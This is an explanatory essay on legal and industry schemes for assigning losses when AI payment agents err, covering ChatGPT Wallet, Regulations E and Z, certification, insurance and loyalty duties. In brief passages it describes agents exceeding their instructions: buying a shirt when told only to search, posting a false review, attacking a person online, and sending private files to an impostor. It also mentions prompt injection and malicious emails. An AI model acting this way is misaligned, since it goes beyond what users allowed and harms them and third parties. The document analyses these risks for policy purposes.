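Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agents in April 2025. Each protects the customer's card number by giving the agent a token to use instead. Visa later added signed messages that let a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. These measures can't show whether the agent understood its user.

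In November 2026 OpenAI tried again with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet to both hide card details from agents and require a security check for every purchase. It is initially available to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents.

ChatGPT Wallet users add a card once, then review the items, total and card before each purchase and approve them with a face or fingerprint scan (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). The card network then supplies a substitute card number for the payment. Customers keep their cards' existing protections for eligible disputes, such as when an item is defective.

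This approval step would have stopped the egg order that OpenAI's earlier agent placed for Geoffrey Fowler. In the holiday case, its effect would depend on what the screen showed. If the screen said "beachfront hotel", Maya would read the lie and believe it, so the travel company would have deceived her in the ordinary sense. If it showed only the hotel's name and the price, her approval would make it harder to blame the agent, though she still wouldn't know where the hotel was.

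The approval step may not last. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The wallet would then work more like AP2 does when the user is away. Some retailers have also banned agents, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), and the wallet can't help on their sites.

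### When a bank has to refund a payment

In the United States, the main federal rule for debit cards and electronic bank transfers is Regulation E. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. If a thief uses her card, she usually loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if a statement shows the transfers and she doesn't report them within 60 days.

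The rule has an exception that is important for agents. When a customer gives someone her card or login, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised, even if they go beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. If Maya lends her brother her debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $500, the bank owes her nothing.

The exception refers to a "person", and its drafters were thinking of relatives and co-workers. But arguing that her agent is not a person probably wouldn't help Maya. If the agent is only a tool, she made the transfer herself, so it was not unauthorised. If the company running the agent is the person she gave access to, the exception applies.

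Her argument is stronger if an attacker takes over the agent and has ten cameras sent to himself. She never gave him access, and under the official commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got access by fraud or robbery. The bank could reply that the payment came from an agent she had chosen, using a login she had supplied, and it isn't clear which side would win.

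Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, Robert Martin lent his card to a business associate and said he had told the man to spend no more than $500. The bill came to about $5,300. The court held Martin responsible because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card.

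A credit card customer with a good claim against a seller can often raise it against the card issuer too, and refuse to pay what she still owes for the purchase. Debit cards don't give customers this further right. To use it, the customer must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the seller. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. Where an online purchase takes place depends on state law.

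The card networks also have their own dispute rules for debit and credit cards. These let a bank reverse a payment for goods or services that don't match the seller's description.

### Maya's $4,800

If Maya's agent paid by debit card, Regulation E would not help her. She had given the agent access to her money and told it to spend up to $5,000, and it spent $4,800. The seller's lie doesn't make the transfer unauthorised. She would have to rely on the card network's rules or on the travel company, and the money would already be out of her account during the dispute.

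If the agent paid by credit card, the payment would still be authorised, but Maya could refuse to pay the issuer because the travel company had misdescribed the hotel. She could withhold only the amount still unpaid when she first complained, which would be $3,000 if she had already paid $1,800 of the bill. But the company might argue that she couldn't have relied on a description she never read.

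That argument should matter less under the card networks' rules. A dispute over a misdescribed purchase depends mainly on whether the purchase matches its description, and a hotel listed as on the beach but located several miles inland does not match, no matter who read the listing. These rules may give Maya a simpler remedy than the law of fraud or misrepresentation, though she would still need a copy of the description.

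Suppose Maya had signed an open mandate for a holiday costing up to $5,000, and the agent had signed the final order. The record would prove that the purchase was within her limits, which would end any argument that it was unauthorised. But it would also contain an order signed by the travel company, and if that order said "beachfront hotel", she would have excellent evidence of the lie.

If the order gave only the hotel's name, the dates and the price, the beach might be mentioned only in a message between the agents. The mandate would then help the seller more than it helped her. AP2 doesn't specify what an order must contain, so the seller's choice of wording could decide the dispute.

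### Authorised, delivered and still wrong

An agent's purchase can go wrong even when no one lies. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a trip for at most $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment and every company delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is not what the family wanted.

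*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a simpler failure. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop records the order, the provider records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The agent can pay because the user approved its access weeks earlier, and the shop cannot know that today's instruction was only to look.

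In both examples the user bears the loss unless someone else volunteers to cover it, because her bank will probably treat the payment as authorised. How much she loses depends more on the shop's returns policy than on who was at fault. An unwanted shirt may cost her only the postage, while the family could lose the full price of its flights.

Kiplinger reported that American Express was the only credit card company offering protection against incorrect AI purchases, and suggested that other users give their agents a separate bank account with a small balance. The small balance limits the loss but does not settle who should pay for it.

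Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve these limits before the agent started, and a signed record of them would follow the task from the provider to the shop and the payment service. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some agents to keep records of what they do for users and direct a federal agency to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority. It does not expressly require records that connect the different companies.

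A connected record would settle the shirt dispute, because the instruction was clear. It would help the family less, because they could have specified the weekend, but few people would think to mention checked bags. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs, and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have protected Maya, but only if she had thought of it in advance or her provider had suggested it.

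### Credentials that identify agents

Some proposals would give agents a verifiable identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems people already use to log in to websites. An agent would carry three linked credentials, one identifying its user, one identifying the agent, and one recording what the user had allowed it to do. A shop could then check that an agent represented a particular customer and had permission to spend that customer's money.

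Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, would also check the software. Their scheme takes a "fingerprint" of the agent's model and another of its behaviour over time, to detect whether someone has secretly replaced the model with a malicious one. A signed, time-limited delegation ties the agent's actions to a responsible human, who could not later disown them.

Shops and platforms would gain the most from a fingerprint, because they could trace an agent to someone. So would people like Scott Shambaugh, whom an anonymous person's agent attacked online. People with good reasons for anonymity would object. A fingerprint could also be a nuisance for users of OpenClaw, who can change models whenever they like.

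Agents have little reason to identify themselves if websites then block them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which platforms treat users' agents like malicious bots and developers look for ways around the blocks. The paper argues that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. In return, agents would disclose their purpose and whom they represent, and platforms would restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. Platforms that earn money from advertising would probably resist, since an agent can skip the advertisements.

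Credentials could help in the files case if Maya's agent required one before sending private documents. But the impostor claimed to have lost her phone, and many people keep credentials on their phones, so Maya would still need a separate recovery method. Credentials would not settle the other two cases, because everyone already knows that Maya's agent booked the holiday and posted the review, and the dispute is over who should pay.

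### Certified delegation

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) connects agents' access to platforms with responsibility for harm, using an economic model of a user, the agent's provider and a platform. If the platform can block agents at will, the provider and the user have less reason to invest in making an agent work well there. If users can bring any agent they like, the provider has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people.

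Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents as a compromise. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being software, but could exclude one that was uncertified or broke the rules. To qualify, an agent would have to stay within its user's authorisation, collect only the data it needed, keep reliable logs and stop when the user withdrew permission. Its provider would also need procedures for dealing with prompt injection. They favour independent auditors under public oversight when a platform would otherwise be judging agents it competes with.

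Certification gave the best overall result in 13 of 14 versions of the model. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, not to estimate the effects in any real market. The model doesn't determine who should pay when something goes wrong, but Zhang and Xu suggest dividing responsibility according to who can best control each risk.

| Party | Main responsibilities suggested by Zhang and Xu |
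|---|---|
| Agent's provider | Actions beyond the user's authorisation, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance |
| Platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, refusals without recorded reasons, careless login security |
| User | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failure to update standards after a known risk |

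Users benefit a good deal from this arrangement because they are responsible mainly for what they do knowingly. Platforms would object to losing their veto. Small providers might object to the cost, especially since Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. It is hard to see how the foundation behind OpenClaw could certify software that each user can rewrite.

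The scheme works best in the files case, where the provider would be responsible for a privacy breach that its agent caused. It would also help the tradesman, because Zhang and Xu want agents to get additional confirmation before sending messages that materially affect third parties. Maya would then have seen the false review before it appeared. If she had approved it without checking, responsibility might shift to her.

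The suggested division of responsibility leaves only the holiday case unresolved. Maya gave her agent an honest instruction and the agent stayed within its authorisation, but the scheme has no category for a seller that lies to a certified agent. If the travel company went out of business, the scheme would not determine whether Maya or her provider should bear the loss.

### Charging whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply

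Wagman suggests settling such questions in advance, for example by placing each loss on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized this idea in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. The rule is meant to reduce the total cost of accidents and precautions, whether or not the party that pays was at fault.

Suppose one hotel booking in every 1,000 is based on a false location and each mistake costs the traveller $2,000, so the expected loss is $2 per booking. If a provider can make its agent check each address on a map for five cents, while Maya would need ten minutes to do it herself, the provider should bear the loss, which gives it a good reason to spend the five cents. But the travel company could have prevented the loss for nothing by telling the truth, so it should pay first, and the provider should pay if the company can't.

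Wagman points to a precedent in the card industry. When American shops were moving from magnetic strips to chips, the card networks changed their rules so that a shop or bank that had not adopted chips bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

That rule was easy to apply because anyone could see whether a shop had a chip reader. It is much harder to tell who could most cheaply have prevented an agent's bad judgment. Wagman lists five candidates: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the seller whose agent obtained better terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the company that processed the payment. The companies writing the current standards are unlikely to decide which of these should bear the loss, since each would prefer someone else to pay.

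Users would gain where a cheap automatic check exists, and careful companies would gain over careless ones. Providers would object that they would look like the cheapest preventers in almost every case, because they can change the software for everyone at once. The accusation case shows how uncertain the test can be. Maya could have prevented the false review by adding "show me before you post anything", or the provider could have made that the default. The default would protect more people, but it would also slow down every user who wants an agent to post without asking, and nobody has measured by how much.

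### Making providers pay when agents exceed their instructions

A simpler rule would make the provider pay whenever its agent goes beyond what the user told it to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that an enforcement attorney from New York supported this approach at a banking conference in November 2026. The rule would reverse the result under Regulation E, where a customer bears the loss if someone she gave access to exceeds her instructions.

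Fowler would have got his $31 back, and the shirt buyer would have a clear claim. Banks would also gain, since they would have someone to bill for the loss. PYMNTS notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, so banks are badly placed to judge these disputes themselves.

Providers would worry that customers who regretted a purchase could falsely claim they had never asked for it. AP2's designers already list this as a type of misuse. A signed record of the instruction would deter such claims. Without one, the best evidence would often be a log kept by the provider, who would be the defendant.

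The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as exceeding an instruction. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes a warning from the law firm Gamma Law that an AI told to reduce transaction costs might send a payment through an intermediary that creates legal trouble for its user. The agent would have followed its instruction, but the user would not have wanted the result. A provider could escape the rule by arguing that almost any bad purchase fell within a vague request.

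The rule would not help in the holiday case, because Maya's agent never exceeded its instructions. It would help the tradesman only if it covered harm to outsiders as well as refunds to users.

### Insurance

Insurance could pay victims while fault is still in dispute. Zhang and Xu mention it along with bonds and money held in escrow. Ramil and colleagues propose attaching collateral to an agent's actions in advance. Wagman argues that clear liability rules would help create an insurance market, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it.

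Insurers also need to know how often agents fail, and nobody knows. If one user in 10,000 lost $3,000 each year, the average loss would be 30 cents per user, but at one user in 100 it would be $30. An insurer that assumed the lower rate could therefore charge a hundredth of what it needed to cover its losses.

Losses from agents may also happen at the same time. A car insurer can cover many drivers because they don't all crash on the same day. But millions of people may use the same model, and one malicious email that works on it could produce thousands of claims within hours. An insurer would have to hold a lot of money in reserve or exclude such attacks, which are among the risks users most need covered.

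Victims of careless users and bankrupt companies would gain the most from compulsory insurance. Careful users would object to subsidising people who let an agent post and spend without supervision, unless insurers charged those people more. Providers of free software might have no income to pay premiums with.

The type of policy matters too, although none could make the friend's diagnosis private again. Under a policy that covered Maya's own losses, the insurer could refund the $4,800 without deciding whether anyone had deceived her. A liability policy would pay the tradesman only after he had shown that Maya or the provider was legally responsible, which is the hardest part of his case.

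### An enforceable duty of loyalty

A human agent may not take secret commissions, but no such duty applies to software. Wagman wants enforceable standards for whose interests a consumer's agent serves, how its provider discloses payments from sellers, and how outsiders can check that it followed its mandate. Financial regulators dealt with a similar conflict of interest by requiring brokers and advisers to disclose it and to act in their clients' best interests.

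OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change. A duty would be easier to impose before providers come to depend on commissions. Users would gain, as would sellers who can't afford to pay for a recommendation. Companies planning to offer free, ad-funded agents would object, and some users might prefer a free agent with a disclosed bias to a loyal one with a monthly fee.

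Enforcement would be difficult because a user rarely sees the options her agent rejected. In the experiments on shopping agents, a product's position on the page changed what the models chose even when nobody had paid for placement. A regulator would have to run many test purchases to tell whether a hidden commission or an ordinary quirk of the model caused an agent's choices.

A duty of loyalty would help Maya only if her provider had a stake in the travel company's sale, because a completely loyal agent can still believe a false description. In the files case, her agent sent the folder because it thought it was obeying her. The tradesman would gain nothing, because the duty is owed to Maya, and an agent that cared only about her interests might have attacked him more readily.
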